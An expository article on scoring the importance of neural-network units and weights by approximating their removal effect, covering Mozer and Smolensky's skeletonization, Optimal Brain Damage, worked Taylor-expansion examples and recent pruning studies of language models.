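# Estimating how much a unit or weight matters by approximating the effect of its removal

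## Networks, errors and the idea of measuring a part by removing it

An artificial neural network consists of many simple numerical parts, and training sets their values without showing what each part does. One way to find out how much a part matters is to remove it from the trained network and measure how much worse the network performs. In the late 1980s researchers began to use this measure to decide which parts of a network to delete and to work out what the remaining parts did. Removing every part in turn took too much computing time, so they looked for formulas that would predict the effect of a removal from numbers that are quick to compute, mostly derivatives. Researchers now apply closely related formulas to language models.

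A formula that approximates the effect of removing a part can mispredict that effect. Even when the prediction is correct, the effect can be a poor guide to what the part contributes, for instance because a second part does the same job and makes up for the removed one.

### Units, weights and error

The basic element of a network is the unit, which holds a single number, its activation. Units pass their activations to other units over connections, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that multiplies whatever passes along it. In the standard scheme, which Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, describes, a receiving unit adds up these products together with a constant of its own, the bias. The sum is its total input, x. The unit then turns x into its own activation, y, with an S-shaped squashing function, typically the logistic function:

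y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An input of 0 gives 0.5, an input of 2 gives 0.88 and an input of 10 gives 0.99995. The curve is almost flat near either end. A unit there is saturated, meaning that small changes in its input hardly change its output, although a large enough change could still move it off the flat part.

NETtalk, a well-known network of the period, has 18,629 weights, counting biases. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. It takes in seven letters of English text at a time and produces the speech sound of the middle one. Its 203 input units receive the text, and its 26 output units produce the answer. The 80 units between them are called hidden because they do neither directly.

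Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, take the difference between each output unit's activation y and its correct value d, square it, and add up the squares over all output units and all training cases:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error function, E. This requires the slope of E with respect to every weight, meaning the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. The obvious way to get a slope is to change a weight slightly and run the network again. For a network with a million weights, this takes a million and one runs for each training case, according to *How the backpropagation algorithm works* in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*.

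Back-propagation computes all the slopes with one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as two forward passes. The forward pass computes the activations. The backward pass starts at the output units, where the slope of the error with respect to an activation is y − d. Multiplying this by the slope of the squashing function gives the slope with respect to the unit's total input. Multiplying again by a connection's weight gives that connection's contribution to the slope for the sending unit's activation, and the sum over all the sending unit's outgoing connections is the full slope. The procedure then repeats one layer down. The slope for a weight is the sending unit's activation times the slope for the receiving unit's total input. The backward pass also gives a slope for the activation of every hidden unit, which made it useful for judging units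 as well as training weights.

### From a slope to a prediction

A slope describes what happens at the network's present state. To predict what happens some distance away, the standard tool is the Taylor expansion, which builds up the value of a function at a distant point from its derivatives at the present one. For an error that depends on a single weight w, and a change δ in that weight, it begins

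change in E ≈ (slope × δ) + ½ (curvature × δ²)

where the curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Stopping after the slope gives a first-order estimate, as if the error followed a straight line. Keeping the curvature gives a second-order estimate, which follows a parabola.

Take a single logistic unit with no bias, one input that always equals 1, a weight of 2 and a correct output of 1. Its output is 0.881, so the error is ½ × 0.119², or 0.0071. At this weight, the error has a slope of −0.0125 and a curvature of 0.0206. Two changes to the weight give the following results.

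| Change in the weight | Actual rise in error | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 2 to 1.9 | 0.00136 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 |
| from 2 to 0 | 0.118 | 0.025 | 0.066 |

Both estimates are good for the small change. For the removal of the weight, the first-order estimate gives about a fifth of the true effect and the second-order estimate a little over half. At a weight of 2, the unit is on the flattening part of its curve, and the derivatives there barely reflect the steep part it crosses as the weight goes to zero. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on these networks, object more generally that a Taylor approximation is reasonable for small changes, but deleting a weight need not be a small change. With more than one weight, each pair of weights also has its own curvature, and the full table of these curvatures, the Hessian, grows with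 the square of the number of weights.

### Two reasons to want the number

Researchers at the time had a practical reason to shrink networks. A network with many weights can fit its training cases in many ways, and not all of them carry over to new cases. A version of NETtalk with 120 hidden units got 98% of the sounds right on the 1,000 common words it had trained on, but 77% on a 20,012-word dictionary before any further training. In *Skeletonization*, which appeared in the proceedings of a 1988 conference, Mozer and Smolensky wrote that networks with many hidden units learn fast, while networks with few learn slowly but tend to generalize better. They proposed training a large network and then removing the unnecessary units.

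Mozer and Smolensky also wanted to know what the units were doing. They complained that the inside of a network looks like "a big pile of goo". Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already examined the hidden units in NETtalk, with mixed results. About a fifth of the units were highly active for any given input. A few had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. Three networks with different random starting weights ended up with completely different weights, yet grouping their activity patterns by similarity produced much the same groups, with vowels separate from consonants. These groups describe the hidden layer as a whole but reveal little about any one unit. Mozer and Smolensky wanted a number for how much each unit mattered. They were also willing to prefer a simple network that was right on 95% of cases to a complicated one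 that was right on all of them, if that made it possible to describe the network in a few rules.

Both aims require knowing how much the error changes when a unit is removed. People look for the units with the smallest change when trimming a network and the largest when trying to explain it. The measure suits trimming better, because the damage from a deletion is what someone trimming a network wants to know. It is a less direct guide to what a unit does. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that no single unit or connection in NETtalk was essential, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them did anything.

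### The removal effect and its cost

Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as

relevance = E without the unit − E with the unit

with E taken over the training set. The same subtraction works for a weight or an input, and "removal effect" is a convenient general name for the result. The rest of the network stays as it was, with no retraining to repair the loss. A large positive value means that the network depended on the part, a value near zero means that the part could go at no cost, and a negative value means that the network does better without it. Removal here means setting the unit's activation or the weight to zero, which is itself a choice, since one could put the unit's average activation in its place.

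A part's measured importance also depends on the error function and the data. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019. Deleting the 30% of its neurons (units in some of its layers) that ranked lowest by weight size left the model with a perplexity of 74.6, where higher perplexity means worse text prediction. Randomly deleting attention heads, the components that carry information between words, was worse by this measure, with a perplexity of 140.1. But on a test of choosing the right one of two names to complete a sentence, the model with the missing neurons was right only 17.7% of the time, well below chance, so it usually preferred the wrong name.

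The removal effect is simple to calculate, but each part needs its own pass through the training set. Measuring n units with p training patterns therefore takes about n × p presentations, plus one pass with the network intact. Mozer and Smolensky added that the calculation is even harder when the training set keeps changing or the experimenter does not have it.

NETtalk illustrates how long removal tests would have taken in 1987. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that a network of 10,000 weights processed about two letters a second during training on a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer. A removal test needs only the forward pass, about half of that work, but the full NETtalk has nearly twice as many weights, so two letters a second is a fair guess for it too. At five letters a word, one pass through the 1,000-word list would take about 42 minutes. Testing the 80 hidden units one by one would take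 about 56 hours, and testing all 18,629 weights would take about a year and a half.

Faster machines do not remove the problem, because computing time grows faster than the network. Reed and Marks work out that a single forward pass takes time proportional to the number of weights, W. There are W weights to test, so one round of tests with M training patterns takes time proportional to M × W². A more careful method is to delete only the weight whose removal does the least harm, test the remaining weights again, and repeat, which can bring the total to M × W³.

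### Why large weights do not settle the matter

Reading importance off the weights takes no extra computation, and there was a reasonable argument for it. Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight by 0.2% after each training step. After long training, the shrinkage balanced the pull of the error on each weight, and they took a weight's final size as a sign of its usefulness. At this balance point, the slope of the error is proportional to the weight, so the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the weight, which is weight times slope, is proportional to the weight squared. Ranking weights by size therefore gives the same order as ranking them by that estimate. But this holds only with this kind of shrinkage and once training has settled, and the estimate is still only first-order, with the shortfall seen in the example above. The argument also applies only to single weights, so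 it does not justify judging a unit by the sum of its outgoing weights.

Mozer and Smolensky gave four reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may still matter little, including the following three. First, its effects can cancel. If it sends equal signals to two units that respond alike, and those units have weights of 3 and −3 to the output, their contributions sum to zero. Second, the receiving units can be saturated. A signal of 4 that raises a unit's total input from 6 to 10 moves its output only from 0.9975 to 0.99995, whereas the same signal raising the input from −2 to 2 moves the output from 0.12 to 0.88. Third, the receiving units may themselves have small outgoing weights, so even large changes in their activations have little effect on the network's output.

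Mozer and Smolensky's fourth reason is that the unit's activity can be nearly constant. A unit with an activation of 0.9 on every pattern and an outgoing weight of 5 always contributes 4.5, which a larger bias on the receiving unit could replace. Setting the unit to zero without adjusting the bias takes 4.5 away from the receiving unit on every pattern, which could raise the error a great deal. The removal effect as they defined it can therefore be large for a unit that carries no information about the input, so this reason, unlike the others, is an objection to their definition as well as to the weights.

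They also compared weights with the effects of removing inputs in a very small network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Input A alone was enough to give the right answer, and the other inputs correlated with it to lesser degrees or not at all. Averaged over 100 training runs, the weight from A was 3.15, less than four times the weight of 0.83 from input C. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, about ninety times the increase of 0.06 from removing C. The weights followed the correlations in the training data and made C look much more important to the network than it was.

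Recent work on language models supports the same conclusion on a much larger scale. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the two largest weights to zero in each of five models and saw practically no change. Perplexity in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, stayed at 12.21. In five other models, they zeroed between one and six weights that earlier researchers had located by looking for spikes in the activations, and the models collapsed. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951, even though its top weights are smaller than those in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.83 against 1.20). The experiment shows that a model can do without some of its largest weights, but since the two groups contain different models, it does not show that a search for spikes would have found weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B whose removal makes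 the model collapse.

Size can also mislead in the opposite direction, because parts with small weights can matter. When Faumi deleted half or more of GPT-2's attention heads, starting with those that ranked lowest by weight size, the deleted heads included some that the name test depends on, and the model fell to near chance. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) multiplied the size of each weight by the size of the activations entering it. Deleting weights by this product, without retraining, worked clearly better than deleting them by size alone.

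The weights out of a unit mostly don't reflect what happens further along in the network. A derivative computed by back-propagation does, because the backward pass adds up routes with opposite signs, multiplies by the near-zero slope of a saturated unit, and multiplies by the onward weights. Mozer and Smolensky therefore used a derivative, taken with respect to an imaginary gate on each unit. The worked example shows that this measure also calls for caution, because a small derivative at a saturated unit can mean that the part hardly matters, or only that a small change to it hardly matters.

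## Skeletonization: estimating a unit's relevance from one derivative

A unit is either in a network or out of it, but a derivative needs a quantity that can change by small amounts. Mozer and Smolensky obtained one by attaching an imaginary multiplier, α, to every input unit and hidden unit. They called it the unit's attentional strength. It works as a gate, because it multiplies whatever the unit sends out, so that a receiving unit j has the activation

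y_j = f(Σ w_ji α_i y_i)

where y_i is the activation of sending unit i, w_ji is the weight from i to j, and f is the squashing function. With every gate at 1, this is the ordinary network. With α_i at 0, unit i has no influence on anything further along, which amounts to removing it. The unit's relevance is then a difference between two gate settings:

relevance of unit i = (E at α_i = 0) − (E at α_i = 1)

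### From the gate to a score

The slope of the error with respect to the gate, at 1, is the value that the ratio

[(E at γ) − (E at 1)] / (γ − 1)

approaches as the gate setting γ gets close to 1. Mozer and Smolensky assumed that this ratio stays roughly the same when γ goes all the way down to 0. There the top of the ratio is the relevance and the bottom is −1, which gives

relevance ≈ −(slope of E with respect to α_i, at α_i = 1)

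Mozer and Smolensky used the right-hand side as the unit's relevance score. It is a first-order estimate of how much the error would rise if the gate went from 1 to 0. A positive score means that closing the gate slightly would raise the error, so the network presumably needs the unit. The calculation uses only the slope at 1, so the network doesn't need actual gates, which they described as a notational convenience.

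Back-propagation supplies the slope at almost no extra cost. If the gate rises by a small amount ε, the signal leaving the unit rises by ε × y_i, and the error changes by that amount times the slope of the error with respect to the unit's activation. Dividing by ε and adding up over the training patterns gives

score of unit i = −Σ (activation of i) × (slope of E with respect to that activation)

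If a hidden unit has an activation of 0.5 and a slope of −0.4 on some pattern, that pattern adds 0.2 to the unit's score. The product is usually called activation times gradient, where a gradient is a slope or a list of slopes. The backward pass already computes the slopes for the hidden units, and extending it by one layer gives the slopes for the inputs.

On the minicomputer that trained NETtalk, testing the 80 hidden units by removal on a thousand words would have taken about 56 hours. One forward and one backward pass over the same words would have taken about an hour and a half and also produced scores for the 203 input units.

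Researchers still use this calculation. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) puts a gate on each attention head of a translation model and of BERT, a language model from 2018, and derives the same product, with the head's whole output vector in place of a single activation. *PruneShift* (2026), a framework for evaluating decisions about which parts of a model to delete, also uses the slope at an open gate as its first-order estimate. For several units removed together, this estimate is the sum of their scores, which ignores any interaction between them.

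### Relevance as an area

The assumption that the ratio at 0 resembles the ratio near 1 is the weak point of the derivation. A graph makes the resulting error easy to see. Imagine opening a unit's gate gradually from 0 to 1 and plotting, at each setting, how fast the error is falling. The area under this curve is the total fall in error between the two ends, which is exactly the true relevance. The score is the height of the curve at its right-hand end. Since the gate's range has a width of 1, using the score as the estimate amounts to replacing the area under the curve with that of a rectangle of that height. The estimate is right if the curve is level, too low if the curve slopes down towards the right, and too high if it slopes up. (A curve that rises and falls may also come out right by luck.)

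A single output unit shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose the correct output is 1, the unit's activity is a, and the gate is on the output unit itself. Without the factor of ½, the squared error at gate setting α is (1 − αa)². This is 1 with the gate closed and (1 − a)² with the gate open, so the true relevance is 1 − (1 − a)². The slope at an open gate gives an estimate of 2a(1 − a). The table also gives the figures for the absolute error, |1 − αa|.

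| Activity a | True relevance, squared error | Score, squared error | True relevance, absolute error | Score, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At an activity of 0.2, the curve under squared error falls only from 0.40 to 0.32, and the score is about 11% too low. At 0.9, the curve falls from 1.8 to 0.18. The true value is the curve's average height, 0.99, but the score is its height at the last and lowest point, which is less than a fifth of that. The scores also rank the units incorrectly, because removing the unit at 0.9 would raise the error most, yet that unit has the lowest score of the three.

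So the estimate is worst where the network has learned best, which is a problem for a method meant for trained networks. The curve in this example is a straight line, but curves in real networks can be less regular. Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, plotted the error against the gate for units in trained networks and found shapes too complex for a straight line or a parabola to fit. Some later methods sample the slope at several points along the path, which brings the estimate closer to the area but requires more passes.

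### Why the score vanishes at a minimum

A more general problem is that, at a minimum of the training error, the slope with respect to the gate is zero for every input and hidden unit, however much damage removing the unit would do. Lowering a unit's gate from 1 to 0.9 has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights by a tenth, and at a minimum no small change in the weights has a first-order effect on the error.

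The algebra is short. The slope of the error for the weight w_ji is y_i × δ_j, where δ_j is the slope for the receiving unit's total input. Multiplying by the weight and adding up over all the units that i feeds into gives

Σ w_ji × y_i × δ_j = y_i × Σ w_ji × δ_j = y_i × (slope of E with respect to y_i)

The right-hand side is activation times gradient, so a unit's score is minus the sum of each outgoing weight times its gradient. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) includes this identity in a proof about a family of scores built from weight times gradient, and counts skeletonization as an early member.

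A small example shows the cancellation. A hidden unit has an activation of 1 in each of three training cases, and it feeds an output unit that has no squashing function and no other input. The correct outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The single output with the smallest squared error is their average, so training brings the weight to 2/3 and leaves an error of 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9, or 0.67. Without the hidden unit, the output is 0 in all three cases and the error is 2, so the unit's true relevance is 1.33. But the three products that make up the score are 0.44, 0.44 and −0.89, which add up to zero.

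Training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, so the scores are small and unreliable rather than zero. They depend partly on where training stopped.

### The absolute-error repair

Mozer and Smolensky dealt with this by using two error measures. They trained the weights on the squared error and computed the scores from the absolute error, the sum of |d − y| over output units and patterns. This takes a separate backward pass. The slope of the squared error with respect to an output shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, while the slope of the absolute error has magnitude 1 until the output is exactly right. A minimum of the squared error is also not usually a minimum of the absolute error, so the cancellation need not happen. In the example with three cases, the absolute error is 1.33 with the hidden unit and 2 without it, and the score matches the true relevance of 0.67.

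Their demonstration used a network with four on/off inputs, A to D, and two hidden units. The output should be on when A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). Back-propagation found a solution in which one hidden unit responded to the rule and the other to the exception. The rule alone gives the right answer in 15 of the 16 cases. Over 100 training runs, the rule unit had an average score of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, with standard errors of 0.003 and 0.005. Scores computed from the squared error were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which reverses the order.

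The reversal happens because the exception is always the last pattern the network learns, so it still has the largest error when training stops. Suppose the error is 0.01 on each of the fifteen other patterns and 0.2 on the exception. The slopes of the squared error then add up to 0.3 in size for the fifteen patterns and 0.4 for the exception. Under the absolute error, all the patterns have slopes of the same size, so the fifteen outweigh the exception. The standard of comparison in this experiment was the number of cases each unit handles, which is sensible but is not a measured removal effect.

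The repair changes the quantity being estimated, since the true relevance in the three-case example is 1.33 by one measure and 0.67 by the other. It also leaves the output unit's squashing function in place. For a logistic output with a target of 1, moving from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces the slope of the squared error with respect to the unit's total input about 1,260-fold. The slope of the absolute error still falls 25-fold because the logistic curve flattens. Mozer and Smolensky stopped training once every output was within a set margin of its target, which helps by keeping the outputs off the flattest part of the curve.

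Other researchers handle the vanishing slope differently. Michel and colleagues take the absolute value of the product on each example before averaging, and report that this was crucial to stop examples with opposite signs from cancelling. According to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Molchanov and colleagues made a related argument. They kept a first-order estimate for parts of image networks, arguing that the slopes average out to zero near a minimum but still vary. However, a sum of absolute values, which is 1.78 in the example with three cases, no longer estimates the rise in total error. It reflects how strongly the unit affects the error in either direction, so a unit that does harm on half of the examples can look as valuable as one that always helps.

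*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) avoids the minimum by scoring the network before any training. It puts a gate on each weight and scores the weight by the absolute slope of the loss with respect to the gate at 1, measured on a single batch of about a hundred examples. It then deletes the weights with the lowest scores and trains the rest. The gradients are far from zero at random starting weights, so the scores don't vanish as they would at a minimum. But they measure how much each connection affects an untrained network, not how much a trained network would lose without it.

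Mozer and Smolensky had one more practical difficulty. The slope fluctuated strongly during training, so they smoothed it with a running average:

new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × latest estimate

A measurement loses about half its influence on the smoothed score after three more updates. "Skeletonization" reports that the smoothed score was more stable and gave better results, although it reflects the network's recent history as well as its present state.

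### Trimming a network

Mozer and Smolensky trained the network until every output was within the margin, computed the scores, removed the unit with the lowest score, and trained the network again. They repeated this a fixed number of times. In each experiment they trimmed either the inputs or the hidden units, though they saw no reason not to trim both.

Mozer and Smolensky chose in advance how many units to remove, so their loop used only the order of the scores and left open when to stop. They suggested that the sizes of the scores might help too, since a sudden jump in the lowest remaining score could mean that the next removal will do real damage. Reed and Marks describe a version that deletes any unit whose score falls below a threshold. This relies more on the sizes, but the example of the single output unit above suggests that the sizes are less reliable than the order.

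The sign of the score also matters. A unit with a negative score is removed first, because the estimate predicts that the network would do better without it. Lee and colleagues object that a criterion of this kind depends on the error before the deletion, and therefore on having already trained the network. They take absolute values instead, which keeps connections with a strong effect in either direction. This makes sense before training, when a connection that raises the error may still become useful, whereas a harmful unit in a trained network is a good candidate for deletion.

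Comparing scores across layers is riskier than comparing them within one. Tanaka and colleagues proved that, ignoring biases, the weight scores in each layer add up to the same total in networks whose units produce output in proportion to their input, such as the rectified units common today. If one layer has ten times as many weights as another, its weights therefore score a tenth as much on average. When Tanaka and colleagues used related scores to delete weights from untrained image networks in one step, they removed every weight in the largest layer, and the networks could no longer learn. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this problem because they ranked units only within a layer. Michel and colleagues, who ranked heads across a whole model, rescaled the scores layer by layer.

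Other researchers at the time added a penalty to the error function that made unneeded weights and units decay during training. Mozer and Smolensky preferred to remove whole units outright, partly because they wanted an explicit measure of relevance and partly because they found it hard to balance a penalty against the main error. Training on both often produced compromises that satisfied neither. The two approaches have since partly merged. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* describes two techniques from 2017 and 2018, Network Slimming and Sparse Structure Selection, in which the gate is a real parameter. The network learns a multiplier for each channel (a group of units in an image network), and a penalty pushes the multipliers towards zero.

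### How well the score matched removal

Mozer and Smolensky compared the score directly with the effect of removal in the cue salience problem, their name for the four-input task in which the weights made input C look too important. The training set had ten patterns, and the figures are again averages over 100 runs.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
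| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| True relevance | 5.36 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Relevance score | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

They concluded that the score and the true relevance give the same qualitative picture. This is right for input A, which is far above the others in both rows. But A's score is less than a tenth of its true relevance, and the three weak inputs are ranked in a different order. Removing B does slightly more damage than removing C or D, yet B has the lowest score, so a trimming procedure that used these averages would delete B first and keep D, which contributes nothing.

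The order matters little here, because deleting B increases the error by only 0.07, while deleting A increases it by 5.36. The gaps between the three low scores are also small enough that they may be noise. But trimming removes the lowest-scoring units first, and those are the units for which the score and the removal effect disagree. The comparison supports using the score to tell an essential input from dispensable ones, but not to estimate the size of the damage or make fine distinctions among units that score near zero.

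The derivation doesn't guarantee that the height of the curve at one end is close to the area under it, so the method has to be justified by its results in practice.

Reed and Marks report that Segee and Carter found a unit's relevance to be a good predictor of how much the error rises when the unit loses its largest weight. Segee and Carter also found that trimmed networks were not significantly more sensitive to damage than untrimmed ones, despite having fewer parts. They also found that the variance of a unit's incoming weights predicted its relevance well. Incoming weights, at least, can evidently carry more information about relevance than the cue salience problem suggests.

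### Results of trimming

The remaining experiments tested the whole loop, including retraining. One used a puzzle from research on human category learning, where the task is to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by seven features. Either of two pairs of features is enough: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. A network with seven inputs and one hidden unit learned the task quickly, but it used nearly all the inputs because six of the seven features were partly correlated with the answer.

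Mozer and Smolensky then trimmed the inputs from seven to two. In all 100 runs, the network ended up with one of the two sufficient pairs. There are 21 possible pairs, so removing inputs at random would succeed only 9.5% of the time. Other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs. This comparison is their best evidence for the score itself, since those procedures also cut seven inputs to two.

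The next task was a multiplexer, a circuit that uses two inputs to select which of four other inputs to copy to the output. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn this within 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) in 17% of 100 runs. Networks that started with eight hidden units and were trimmed to four never failed. They reached the required accuracy after a median of 25 epochs with eight units, and again after 45 epochs in total with four. The networks that started with four units needed a median of 52 epochs.

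Epoch counts slightly understate how much computation the larger network needs. An epoch with eight hidden units takes about twice as much computation as one with four, so the first 25 epochs took about as much as the standard network's entire training, even before adding the passes for computing scores. The trimmed network probably used more computation on a typical run. Its main advantage was that it never got stuck, since a failed run of 1,000 epochs wastes far more computation than the extra used on a typical run.

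The last experiment used random data with no underlying rule to discover. Mozer and Smolensky generated ten training sets, each pairing twenty random 20-element inputs with random 2-element outputs, and ran each set 100 times. Networks that started with two hidden units failed on 17% of runs, compared with 8.3% for networks trimmed from six hidden units to two. The trimmed networks failed less often on nine of the ten sets, including two where the failure rate dropped from 25% and 33% to zero.

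On the tenth set, the trimmed network failed more often than the standard network, in 55% of runs compared with 38%. Without this set, the average failure rates would be 3.1% for the trimmed network and 14.7% for the standard one. The network typically learned this set in 35 epochs with six hidden units, so the trouble came later, as the loop removed units. The loop removes one unit at a time and never puts one back, so it may sometimes have reached a pair of units from which retraining could not recover.

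Both experiments compare starting large with starting small, and the benefit may come mainly from the spare units. Showing that the relevance score helps would require a comparison with networks that also start large but have units removed at random or by weight size. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* interprets the multiplexer result as an effect of size and an early sign of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can learn the task on their own. The parallel is loose, because lottery ticket experiments usually reset the surviving weights to earlier values before retraining, while Mozer and Smolensky continued from the trained weights.

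They were surprised by how easily the networks recovered, since people commonly expected a network with too many hidden units to use all of them to memorize its training set. Removing a unit often left performance within the required margin without retraining, which suggests that the solution was concentrated in some of the units. Sharma and colleagues found the same unevenness in networks trained to compute the cosine function. This unevenness makes trimming easier, but it also makes these experiments a weaker test of the score, because a rough ranking will often do when many units are dispensable and retraining repairs most mistakes.

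Mozer and Smolensky pointed out that the same method could score individual weights if each connection had a gate, and they mentioned that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a very similar procedure for connections. Optimal Brain Damage, the method that Le Cun and colleagues published, instead assumes that the slope is zero after training and uses the curvature to estimate the effect of deleting a weight.

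## Optimal Brain Damage: estimating a weight's saliency from second derivatives

Once training has brought the error's slope with respect to every weight to zero, its curvature can still show which weights matter. If the error rises steeply on either side of a weight's current value, setting that weight to zero will probably increase the error a lot, and if it barely rises, the network can probably do without the weight. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) used second derivatives in this way to find and remove unimportant weights.

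"Optimal Brain Damage" defines the saliency of a parameter, which is the same as its removal effect, as the change in error caused by deleting it. The paper uses the term "parameter" because a single number controlled many connections in the network it tested. When each connection has its own number, a parameter is the same as a weight.

### Three assumptions

Suppose a network has weights u₁, u₂ and so on, and each changes by some amount δu. The Taylor expansion of the error is then

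change in E = Σ g_i δu_i + ½ Σ h_ii δu_i² + ½ Σ h_ij δu_i δu_j + higher terms

where the third sum runs over all pairs of different weights. Here g_i is the slope for weight i, and h_ij is the rate at which that slope changes as weight j changes. The h values make up the Hessian. Those on its diagonal, h_ii, are each weight's own curvature, and the rest, the cross terms, describe how pairs of weights interact. A network with 2,578 parameters, the number in the main experiment, has a Hessian of about 6.6 million entries. Le Cun and colleagues made three assumptions to avoid computing most of them.

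The "extremal" assumption is that training has converged to a minimum, which makes every g_i zero and removes the first sum. No h_ii can be negative at a minimum, so deleting a weight is never estimated to reduce the error. The assumption fails when training stops early, or when training minimizes the error plus a penalty on large weights, since a minimum of that total is not usually a minimum of the error. It also fails for the logistic unit with a weight of 2 in the first section's example, because the error there keeps falling as the weight grows. The curvature term alone gives 0.041 in that example, about a third of the true effect of 0.118.

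The "diagonal" assumption drops the cross terms, so the estimated rise in error from deleting several weights is the sum of the rises from deleting each one alone. This estimate can be wrong when weights contribute to the same output. Suppose two weights of 0.5 each carry a constant input of 1 to an output that should be 1, with no squashing function. The squared error is (1 − u₁ − u₂)², so each weight has a curvature of 2 and a saliency of ½ × 2 × 0.25, or 0.25. That is exactly how much the error rises if either weight is deleted alone. Deleting both raises the error by 1, but their saliencies add up to only 0.5. The sum can also be too high. If the weights are 3 and −3 and the output should be 0, each has a saliency of 9, yet deleting both leaves the error unchanged.

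The "quadratic" assumption is that the error follows a parabola all the way to the point where the weight is deleted, so the higher-order terms don't matter. Squashing functions violate this assumption, especially for large weights, because saturation makes the curvature misleadingly small, as it does the slope. If the logistic unit's weight were 10 instead of 2, its output would be 0.99995 and the curvature would be almost zero. The estimated saliency would be about 0.0000002, but deleting the weight would lower the output to 0.5 and raise the error by 0.125.

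With all three assumptions, only the diagonal sum is left. Deleting weight k means changing it by −u_k, so

saliency of weight k = ½ × h_kk × u_k²

Le Cun and colleagues presented this as an improvement on the approximation that "magnitude equals saliency". Ranking weights by size would give the same order only if all the curvatures were equal. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1.

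### The saliency as a gate's curvature

The formula fits the picture of a gate from the previous section. Put a multiplier α on a weight, so that its effective value is αu. Each derivative with respect to α brings out a factor of u, which makes the second derivative h × u², and the saliency is half of that. Closing the gate changes α by −1, so the second-order estimate of the damage is

rise in E ≈ −(slope with respect to α) + ½ (curvature with respect to α)

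The slope part is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score, applied here to a weight. The curvature part is the saliency.

The same expansion works for a gate α on a unit, and it corrects the estimate in the example of the single output unit with a target of 1. With an activity of 0.9, the squared error (again without the factor of ½) is (1 − 0.9α)². The slope term contributes 0.18, and half the second derivative, 2 × 0.81, contributes 0.81. Their sum, 0.99, is exactly the true relevance because the error is a parabola in α.

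| Activity | Slope part | Curvature part | Sum | True relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The curvature part accounts for more of the relevance as the output gets closer to its target. Its share is less than half at an output of 0.2 but over four-fifths at 0.9, so using it alone suits a network that has finished learning. At an exact minimum, it can account for all of the relevance. In the earlier example with three training cases, the hidden unit's relevance score cancelled to zero, although removing the unit raised the error by 1.33. The curvature for the unit's outgoing weight of 2/3 is 2 in each case, or 6 in total, so the saliency is ½ × 6 × 4/9 = 1.33, which matches the actual increase.

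The score is zero at a minimum because the error's slope there is zero, so the rectangle representing the score has no height. For a parabolic error, the slope plotted against the weight is a straight line that reaches zero at the minimum, and the saliency is the area of the triangle under that line.

### Passing curvature backward

Computing the saliency requires only the diagonal of the Hessian, which can be found without a separate calculation for each weight. Le Cun had derived the method in a 1987 doctoral thesis and had since used it to speed up training. It works like back-propagation, but passes second derivatives back through the network along with the first derivatives.

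Write c for the curvature of the error with respect to a unit's total input x, f′ for the slope of the squashing function at x, and f″ for its curvature. For one training pattern, with the error ½(y − d)² at each output, the steps are:

1. For an output unit, c = f′² + (y − d) × f″.
2. For a hidden unit i, c_i = f′² × Σ w_ji² c_j + f″ × (slope of E with respect to y_i), where the sum covers the units j that i feeds into.
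3. For the weight from i to j, the curvature is c_j × y_i².

The procedure then averages the results over the training set. It multiplies by the squares of the weights, activations and squashing-function slopes that ordinary back-propagation uses. The extra f″ term reuses a slope that the ordinary backward pass has already computed, so the calculation takes about as much computation as another gradient. For the logistic unit with a weight of 2, step 1 gives 0.0110 + 0.0095 = 0.0205. Step 3 leaves this unchanged because the input is constant at 1, and the result matches the curvature of 0.0206 in the first section apart from rounding.

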